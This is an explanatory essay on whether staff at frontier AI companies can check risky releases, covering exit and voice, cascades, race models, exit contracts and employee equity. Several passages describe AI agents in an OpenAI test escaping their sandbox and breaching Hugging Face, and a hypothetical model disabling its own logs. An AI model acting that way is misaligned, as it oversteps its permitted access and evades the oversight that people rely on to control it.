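# Whether employees can act as a safety check on AI companies with commercial reasons to move fast

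## What a staff check on AI safety would have to do

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ people to find out what a new model can do, how it might cause harm and whether its safeguards work. These employees usually know of a danger before anyone outside does, so they might be able to stop the company from taking a risk it should not take. But the company also pays them, often partly in shares, and it stands to earn more if it moves quickly. Employees, executives and legislators disagree about whether staff can act as a safety check under these conditions.

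### Why the question arises

Outsiders mostly know only what developers choose to tell them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites an index that scored 14 developers on transparency in 2024. The average scores were 47% for transparency about the risks of their models, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the models' effects once in use. The scores measure only disclosure, so a company with a low score may still be careful. Independent researchers can learn more by testing released models, although companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. They can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access.

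Regulation closes little of this gap. European law requires developers to disclose some of their risk measures, and Californian law requires them to publish some information about their training data, but Newsom vetoed a broader Californian bill in 2024. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, was still calling on Congress to create an AI regulator, according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it regularly makes such decisions and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

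The companies making these calls are racing to release stronger models, because whoever does so first can win customers and investment from the rest. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, current and former staff of frontier developers argued that financial incentives lead the companies to avoid effective oversight. More than 1,200 employees have since signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which attributes the companies' inability to slow down alone to "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would do better if all held back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi similarly took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose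 to rivals if it fails to automate its research. Anthropic also conceded to investors that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Commercial motives can also give a company reason to listen to worried staff. Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its results. On the day the company went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and release and not to give in to business pressure, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the promise required no sacrifice from the company that day, and the people best placed to notice if he broke it work for him.

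Events in the second half of 2026 made these issues more pressing. In July, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left their closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had to wait five days for OpenAI to come forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, after a sale that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The listing was expected to enrich everyone from early researchers to administrative staff, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2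 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI has not listed. It filed in June and had planned to list in 2026, but by 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already said that the company would be ready in 2027, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* reported.

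### Who sees what, and who decides

Staff in different roles know different things about a model. Safety researchers study how models come to misbehave and how to prevent it. They may understand a type of hazard better than anyone else at the company and still know little about the model due out next month. Evaluators test that model to see whether it gives real help to someone building a weapon, whether it can break into computers, and whether it behaves differently when it seems to be under test. They are often the first to see a bad result. Other staff write the safety reports that developers publish alongside new models. They gather those results and choose the wording, so they know both what the evaluators found and what the public will read.

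Engineers, a larger group, build the training runs and the monitoring tools, and they sometimes find odd behavior in the logs that nobody had designed a test for. Executives set launch dates and budgets, and mostly see summaries.

The people with the most detailed knowledge tend to have the least say over a release, and vice versa. But an on-call engineer may be able to halt a test without asking anyone, and a senior researcher may be able to influence the chief executive. Embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with standing access inside a developer, see some of what staff see but are not employees.

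### The four conditions

For any of these employees to work as a check, four things have to happen:

1. Staff see the hazard.
2. They say so.
3. The concern reaches someone able and willing to act on it.
4. The decision changes.

A company where only the first two conditions hold has staff opinion but not a staff check. The Irish Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on social media in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. He did not tie this estimate to any particular decision that Anthropic was about to make, so it could not by itself stop one. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition is closer to a check because it contains a demand. However, its signatories addressed that demand to Washington, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording. Employees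 who sign a text that their employer helped to write may still influence governments, but they are not restraining the employer against its will.

The fourth condition has to allow for staff being wrong. An evaluator may mistake a quirk of the test for a fault in the model, and a company that delayed a launch whenever anyone objected would release nothing. The check works only if a well-founded concern would change the decision. It may be working even when an executive examines the evidence carefully, finds it weak and launches. But if she would have launched whatever the evidence, there is no check, even if she listened to the objection.

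A staff check works only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the check works about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A law that made it perfectly safe to speak, raising the second probability to 100%, would increase this to 51%. But if executives acted on only one in twenty of the concerns that reached them, the same law would raise the total from about 2.6% to 3.2%. These numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is crude, since people who expect to be ignored are less likely to speak in the first place. But it explains why a remedy can be good in itself and still achieve very little if another condition rarely holds.

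### One fault, four failures

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator named Ana is testing a model that launches in a week. On long tasks, the model sometimes switches off the logging that lets people follow its work.

In the first version of the story, Ana has five days for tests that took three weeks on the previous model, so she drops the longest tasks and never sees the fault. Or she sees a gap in the logs but blames the test software, which has crashed twice that week.

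In the second version, Ana finds the fault and is fairly sure, but not certain, that it is real. A colleague who held up the last launch over a false alarm has not had an interesting project since, and a large block of Ana's shares vests in the spring. She decides to run a few more tests before she bothers anyone, and the model launches while they are running.

In the third, Ana writes to her manager the same afternoon. He believes her but can't change the launch date, so he puts the finding in a weekly summary for the vice-president, who can. In the summary it becomes half a line about logging irregularities, which the vice-president overlooks, so the concern never reaches anyone able to act on it. The vice-president might equally have read it closely and been unwilling to act because she had promised customers the date.

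In the last version, people at the launch meeting discuss Ana's finding for an hour. The head of safety argues for a delay, and everyone agrees that the fault is serious. The company still launches on schedule, with an extra paragraph in the safety report and a promise to fix the problem in the next model. Ana has done everything a conscientious employee could do, but her finding has not changed the model that users get.

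All four versions look the same from outside the company, because the launch happens on schedule, but they need different remedies. More time for testing would help in the first version, and protection for people who speak up would help in the second. In the third, it might help to give evaluators a way to speak directly to the person who sets the date. In the fourth, someone other than the vice-president would need the power to hold the launch.

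The closest real case to the first version is OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the company's technical report on what happened. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents under test. The staff on call traced it and decided the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, another internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

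The people on call had the information and apparently the authority to stop the test, and in Axios' account nobody argued for stopping it and was overruled. They saw a signal but did not think it indicated a hazard, which could explain why they didn't act, without any role for company shares or fear of a manager. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and a dismissed alarm always looks more obvious in hindsight.

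### The channels

An employee who does recognize a hazard has several ways to raise it, which run roughly from the most private to the most public:

- a word to a manager, or to a colleague with more influence;
- a formal report, in writing, to a safety team, a compliance office or the board;
- a petition or open letter, in which many employees make one demand together;
- refusal to do a piece of work, such as running a test on a shortened timetable or signing off a safety report;
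- resignation, silent or with a public statement;
- disclosure to a regulator or another public authority;
- disclosure to the press, or straight to the public in a post.

Employees combine private and public ways of raising concerns. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026, workers at several companies were already discussing the same worries in private group chats. Some of them then pressed executives for a pause, and others posted under their own names, according to The Irish Times.

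Researchers who study organizations call it voice when members stay and raise a concern to change what the organization does, and exit when they leave, with or without a statement. Anthropic's founders chose exit when they left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and in 2021 they started what is now OpenAI's closest rival. Whistleblowing overlaps with both. It occurs when a current or former member of an organization discloses conduct they think is wrong or dangerous, to someone who may be able to act on it. Retaliation is harm that an employer inflicts because someone raised a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay.

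Employees can act on a safety concern in several ways, each with its own limits. Telling a manager is quick and easy, but the outcome depends on the manager. Disclosure to the press can reach millions of people, but it works only if it embarrasses the company or gets a government's attention. A regulator may have power over the company but may need weeks to understand a problem that an evaluator understood in an afternoon. Refusal is unusual because it withholds work the company needs, at least until a colleague agrees to do it. An employee who resigns loses access to the next model, and she may have signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids her to criticize the company even with public facts.

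### Safety frameworks and pay in shares

Staff who raise a concern have a stronger case if they can point to a rule. The main source of such rules is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of thresholds tied to security and deployment safeguards. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields, including AI development. With a framework, Ana can show her vice-president that the company has promised to do something about the fault, without having to argue that it is frightening.

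But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. According to the Tech Trenches newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, when Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped the one line that could have blocked a release. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and argued that a lone pause would not make the world safer. He may be right, but employees can no longer cite that line to object to a release.

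Pay mainly affects whether employees speak up. Equity is the part of pay that staff receive as shares, options (rights to buy shares at a set price) or similar claims on the company's value. It vests, meaning that staff come to own it in installments, often over several years, and an employee who leaves ordinarily loses whatever has not yet vested. If a company grants an engineer 8,000 shares that vest evenly over four years and she resigns after one year, she keeps 2,000 and gives up 6,000. At $97.17, Anthropic's closing share price on its first day of trading, those 6,000 shares would be worth about $583,000.

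Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them. Some companies arrange tender offers, in which staff may sell shares to investors. A stock market listing gives staff access to more buyers, usually after a wait. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most of Anthropic's existing shareholders may not sell for up to 180 days after the listing, though employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. An evaluator who found a serious fault during those months would have to decide whether to report it while much of her wealth still depended on the share price.

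## What economic and organizational theory predicts

An evaluator whose wealth depends on her company's share price can keep quiet, object or leave when she finds a serious fault. The best-known theory of that choice is in the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which covers both customers of declining firms and members of declining organizations.

### Exit and voice

Hirschman got the idea while consulting for Nigeria's national railway, which had worked well until it faced more competition, according to *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy* (2021). Competition weakened the pressure from customers to improve, because those who cared most about good service were the most likely to complain, and they could now switch to trucks. In Hirschman's words, "voice was fatally weakened by exit of the most quality-conscious customers".

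Loyalty can slow these departures. A loyal member puts up with more before leaving, which gives the organization time to correct itself and gives her a reason to stay and fight. Unvested shares also make people slow to leave, but they don't encourage anyone to fight, because an employee fired for objecting usually loses them too. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members who can leave easily and to those who cannot leave at all, but less to those who can leave only with difficulty. Safety staff with large unvested grants are in this last group. They are free to leave but would forfeit shares that most of them would rather keep, and their managers know this.

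Safety teams face the same problem as the railway. The people most worried about a company's conduct have the most reason to resign, and their replacements are people who were comfortable enough to join. After a few departures, the team may raise fewer objections even though nobody on it has changed their mind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that several prominent safety researchers, some of them from OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in 2024 over concerns that commercial timetables were taking precedence over safety. Whatever they achieved by leaving, they could no longer object to launches from inside the company.

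However, a resignation can help the critics who remain. Hirschman thought that some exits come close to voice. He argued that the hippies of his day, unlike the pilgrims and pioneers who had left quietly to live elsewhere, made a show of withdrawing to influence the society they rejected. A researcher who resigns with a detailed public statement does something similar. Colleagues learn that a person they respect found the problem serious enough to give up her job. An executive who has just lost one senior researcher may listen more carefully to the next one who raises concerns.

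How useful a researcher's resignation is to those who stay depends on whether she gives her reasons. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a commentary on Hirschman, describes exit (leaving) as an ambiguous signal on its own and voice (speaking up) as rich in information. If she leaves without explanation, her manager can attribute her departure to something unrelated, such as wanting a shorter commute. A non-disparagement clause therefore removes most of the resignation's usefulness.

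### When one person speaks

A simple inequality shows how pay and fear enter the decision to speak. It is an illustration, not an established result. A person speaks up if

p(B − S) + v > qL

Here p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, and B is the dollar value she puts on avoiding the harm. S is how much her own shares would fall in value if the company acted on her concern. v is the value she puts on speaking for its own sake, perhaps because she would be ashamed to keep quiet. On the other side, q is the chance of retaliation and L is what she would lose from it.

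Suppose S is $500,000 and L is $3 million for two people at the same company. One is a junior employee who has little influence and is easy to punish. The other is an executive who approves releases, so her objection is nearly decisive and few people could punish her for it. In the table, v is zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Junior employee | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the decision (p) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
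| Chance of retaliation (q) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss on shares (pS) | $25,000 | $450,000 |
| Expected cost of retaliation (qL) | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| She speaks if B is above | $12.5 million | about $567,000 |
| The same, with no risk of retaliation | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| The same, with no shares at stake | $12 million | about $67,000 |

A law against retaliation would greatly help junior employees, who find problems, but would barely affect executives, who decide what to do about them. Rules on what executives may own would do more for executives, because freedom from a financial stake greatly changes their position and barely affects that of junior employees.

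The junior employee would also have much more reason to speak if the company listened. If p rose from 0.05 to 0.5, with the same risk of retaliation, she would speak once B passed $1.7 million instead of $12.5 million. The $25,000 figure understates how much her shares matter, because the $3 million she could lose through retaliation may be mostly unvested equity. A company could reduce L by letting fired employees keep their grants, even if firing remained just as likely.

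B is the hardest quantity to estimate. Someone who believes a release could kill thousands of people may value preventing it so highly that she would speak up at any plausible L. But few launches look that dangerous to employees. More often, an evaluator thinks a fault makes a bad outcome slightly more likely, and she isn't certain the fault is real. Her doubt lowers B, and so does the thought that a colleague will probably report the fault anyway.

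### When a stake changes what people believe

The inequality assumes that B and S are independent, so that the executive judges how bad the fault is before considering what a delay would do to her shares. But people often let what they stand to lose affect how serious they think a problem is. In motivated reasoning, people readily accept evidence for a conclusion they want and look hard for flaws in evidence against it, usually without noticing.

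Suppose the executive would value avoiding the harm at $1 million if she were certain the fault was real. With nothing at stake, she would read the test results and put the chance that it is real at 70%. B would then be $700,000, enough for her to object. With her shares at stake, she correctly notes that the test software has crashed before and that the sample was small. She settles on 50%, B falls to $500,000, and she approves the launch. If asked later whether money had influenced her, she could honestly say that she had found the evidence too weak.

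Whistleblower protection does nothing in this case, because the executive has no concern to report. Removing her stake just before the launch meeting may not help much either, if she has spent two years learning to see such faults as minor. Experiments outside AI have tested how far pay biases professional judgment. Bias can also lead people to overestimate a hazard, since a researcher who has built a career on warning about it has a stake in finding it.

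### Why a silent staff can speak suddenly

An employee's decision to object usually depends on what others do. A company can easily fire one objector but would find it very hard to fire forty, so q falls as more people speak, and p probably rises. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a theory on this dependence. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Granovetter's main example was riots, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

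Small differences in thresholds can have very large effects. In a safety team of ten people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with threshold 0 objects to a launch without waiting for anyone. That prompts the person with threshold 1 to object, those two prompt the next, and eventually all ten object. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first objector, even though the team's average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An executive would see a united team in the first case and a lone dissenter in the second, although the two teams are almost identical. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

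According to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), a cascade reaches everyone in a group of N people only if, for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. In the second team, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the cascade stops after one person. If everyone on a team had a threshold of 1, nobody would object, even though each person would need only one other to object first.

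Real people do not always follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups in which each person usually did, but sometimes joined early or held back at random. A small amount of this randomness made cascades less likely to stall at a gap in thresholds, and could start a protest in a group with no natural instigator. These effects grew with group size. A petition circulating among thousands of employees may therefore be less fragile than an objection within a team of ten.

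Colleagues also have to guess at each other's thresholds, and they may guess badly. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for hiding what one wants in order to fit in. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who come to dislike their government conceal it while the opposition looks weak. The government then appears unshakeable, but its support can collapse once a minor event makes the opposition look a little larger. *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on the East European revolutions of 1989, adds that people who hid their views misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* tested the theory in a computer simulation. Cascades were rare but sweeping, and their likelihood depended heavily on how much people knew about what others were doing.

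If employees at AI companies behave the same way, executives can learn little about their views from their silence. Executives might learn more from an anonymous survey, which might also show employees that others share their views. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have set off a cascade of this kind.

Thresholds also help explain when a resignation makes the remaining employees less likely to object. If the person with threshold 0 leaves the team of ten silently, nobody objects. If she leaves with a public statement and her colleagues count it as an objection, the person with threshold 1 objects next, and then the rest do.

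### When the company listens and its rivals don't

Even if a whole team objects and its company delays the launch, a rival may release a similar AI system the following month. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem.

In their model, n teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, which they call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

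Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. At this level no team can do better by changing its own precautions alone.

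With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much (e = 0.5), both would choose complete safety.

Now suppose the staff of one firm win their argument outright, and their firm moves to s = 1 while its rival stays at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows from their assumptions. The cautious firm's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, because it now wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 0.5. Although the staff have met all four conditions for a check on their own company, the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the rival usually wins and is no more careful than before.

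If the rival can see the change and adjusts to it, it no longer has to cut so many corners to win. Its best reply is to raise its safety level to about 0.82, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 12%. But the cautious firm could then benefit by lowering its precautions again. The improvement lasts only if something holds the firm to its promise, and staff with the power to stop a release might be able to do that.

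What rivals know about each other also affects the risk. With the same two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it is equally high if every team's capability is public. On this model, an employee who reveals how capable her company's new system is could make the race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a contrasting finding from a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a moderate pace. The results probably differ because firms can hold back together over time only if each can check on the other, which doesn't arise in a race that firms run once.

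*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that rivalry drives risk-taking. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The three groups did not differ as the researchers had predicted, and participants' attitudes to risk did not explain their choices either. Their opponents' actions and the fear of falling behind seemed to matter more. Executives running a company may behave differently from participants in a game, but the result suggests that convincing them the danger is large may not be enough to make them choose safer development.

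*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that those who race toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) overestimate what they would win and make their opponents more likely to race. If so, racing is against a developer's own interest, and worried employees would only have to convince their executives of this.

Staff who do accept the race model have a reason to keep quiet, because B is small if a rival would cause the same harm anyway. They also have a reason to direct their demands beyond their own employer. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios.

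### Grounds for optimism

The race also gives some employees power. A company that fears losing three months to a rival would find it hard to lose the engineers who run its largest training jobs, because replacements with the same skills are scarce. If a group of them threatens to leave over a release, p goes up and q goes down, but only if they would really leave. Engineers have more of this power than evaluators, because a company that lost its whole evaluation team might launch faster for a while.

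Employees' power may not last, because a company has less to fear from a walkout when AI systems can do more of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

Employees can also make it less profitable for a company to cut corners on safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers reject the product of any developer they catch ignoring safety. Suppose cutting corners doubles a firm's speed. Against a careful rival, it then gets two-thirds of the market in each round instead of half, unless customers find out, in which case it gets nothing. Cutting corners is no longer worthwhile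 once the chance of exposure exceeds 25%. The true figure would be higher, because precautions cost money and there is a prize for finishing first. Staff willing to talk could raise the chance of exposure considerably.

Owning shares might make employees more careful. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares that she cannot sell for years. Delaying a launch to fix a fault would lower the share price by 5%, while launching with the fault might cause an accident that halves it. The delay would cost her $100,000 and the accident $1 million, so the delay is better for her if the chance of an accident is above 10%. In that case, S in the inequality is negative, and her shares give her a reason to speak. The argument fails if she can sell before the accident happens.

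Whether shares encourage caution also depends on whom an accident hurts. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety may lose everything it has gained so far while its rivals lose nothing, so shares would encourage caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a catastrophe that hits every developer, whoever causes it. A developer that holds back may suffer the catastrophe anyway and lose the prize as well. The damage cancels out when the developer compares racing with holding back, so it races however large the catastrophe would be. Shares in such a company therefore give their owners no reason to want it to hold back alone.

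Even an accident at only one company can harm other people far more than it harms the shareholders. An engineer with $2 million in shares can lose at most that amount on them, however many people the accident harms.

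## What share plans, exit contracts and filings show about staff incentives

Employees who leave a company normally keep their vested equity, whatever they later say about the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts let the company take vested equity from people who would not agree to stop criticizing it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement containing a non-disparagement clause with no end date. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a quiet former employee was content or under contract. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity. At the time, staff held this equity as "profit participation units", which gave them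 a claim on future profits and could be worth millions of dollars to a departing employee.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, refused to sign the exit contract when he resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times put the sum at about $1.7 million.

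In the inequality from the previous section, L is what a person would lose through retaliation. L normally shrinks when she leaves, because a company can't demote or dismiss someone who no longer works there. OpenAI's contract kept L high for the rest of her life. This cost OpenAI nothing, because it paid for her silence with equity she had already earned.

On 18 May, a day after Piper's article appeared, Altman apologized on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Piper's second article, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, reported that Altman had signed the April 2023 papers that set up the holding company for staff equity, which included provisions for taking it back. His signature does not prove that he knew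 about them, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. Other leaked papers showed that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to decide whether to sign. When one of them asked for more time, a company representative replied that not signing could affect the person's equity.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the clause also bound the company. Kokotajlo stood to keep his equity, but he had not known that when he made his decision.

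The letter left open who could sell their units. Former staff mostly had to wait for a tender offer to sell, and the leaked documents gave OpenAI wide discretion to exclude people from one. The company could therefore have punished a critic without cancelling any units. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had capped sales by former employees at $2 million in earlier tender offers, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Later that month the company promised to apply the same limits to both groups. This made leaving less costly, but former employees still depend on OpenAI to arrange each sale.

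Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had removed them from its standard severance agreements. He added that Anthropic would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### Stock pay and tender offers

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000. A few very large grants to senior researchers may have pulled this average well above what most employees received.

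OpenAI has also ended its vesting cliff, the time new hires had to wait before they owned any of their shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company cut the wait from a year to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, so that new staff could take risks without fear of losing their jobs before their first shares vested. An evaluator in her third month now has slightly less to lose by objecting, although nearly all of her grant is still unvested.

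In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. They sold about a third less than the $10.3 billion OpenAI had authorized, perhaps because they expected the price to rise. Anthropic staff would have gained a lot by keeping their shares. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the company was planning a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion, and by November investors valued it at more than four times as much, though the share price rose by less than that because the company had also issued new shares.

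### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, became public on 26 October. On 18 November the company set the offer price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed, and it eventually sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at that price (Anthropic, 2026). Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) reported that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 on 23 November. They closed at $81.91 the next day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Members of the public who bought at the offer price then had a small loss. Staff with options had paid or would pay an average of $2.91 a share, so they still had nearly all of their gains.

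Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculated that total at the offer price. Divided among the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed on 30 September, it averages $43.9 million each, or about $42.9 million after subtracting what option holders must pay for their shares. Both averages include unvested equity and ignore tax.

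The typical employee has much less than the average. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. If the 2,800 include the 600, the median employee owns not much more than $10 million, or about a quarter of the average. The research firm Sacra estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company valuation. Both firms used models because Anthropic did not disclose what individual employees own.

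The size of an employee's stake depends more on when they joined than on their rank. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 and that were still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In May 2024 the company advertised for an assistant to manage executives' calendars and expense claims, for $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity. Someone who took that job may now own more equity than a senior safety researcher who joined this year.

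These are accumulated holdings, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's $1.5 million, which is pay for one year. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough upper limit on its yearly figure. It had an operating loss of $567 million, but a profit of $2.46 billion before stock pay and charitable contributions, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Those two items therefore totaled about $3 billion, or $570,000 per employee for the quarter. At that rate, the total would be $2.3 million per employee over a year, but an unknown part of it is charitable contributions.

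### What Anthropic told investors about mission and profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Its prospectus mentions this "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The prospectus also includes the sentence "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

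Some of the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors give shareholders a financial reason to want caution. The company warned that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An Anthropic employee who cannot yet sell her shares could therefore lose money even if the incident happened at OpenAI. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe might cause more damage than it could insure against, according to Mint.

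According to Financial Express, Anthropic also named the loss of key staff as a risk and plans to use part of the money it raised to hire and keep skilled people. It might therefore take resignation threats seriously.

The commentator thezvi thought the prospectus understated both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He may be right about the tone. But companies write risk factor sections largely to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so these sections are weak evidence of what executives would do when a safety test goes badly.

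### How unvested shares could discourage dissent

A hypothetical engineer, Maya, joined Anthropic in early 2024. She received options on 100,000 shares at $1.30 each, the average exercise price for that year, and half of them have vested. On the first day of trading she sold 5,000 shares at the closing price, making about $479,000 before tax. At the 24 November share price, her unvested options are worth about $4 million after subtracting the exercise price. She would ordinarily lose them if Anthropic fired her.

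Now suppose Maya finds a fault in a model, and a delay to fix it would lower the share price by 5%. She would lose about $389,000 on her remaining 95,000 shares, vested and unvested. If her objection had a 5% chance of causing the delay, the expected loss on her shares would be about $19,000. Even a 0.5% chance of dismissal would give her a larger expected loss. So if Maya thought the company might punish her, her unvested equity could keep her quiet even if she had no wish to protect the share price.

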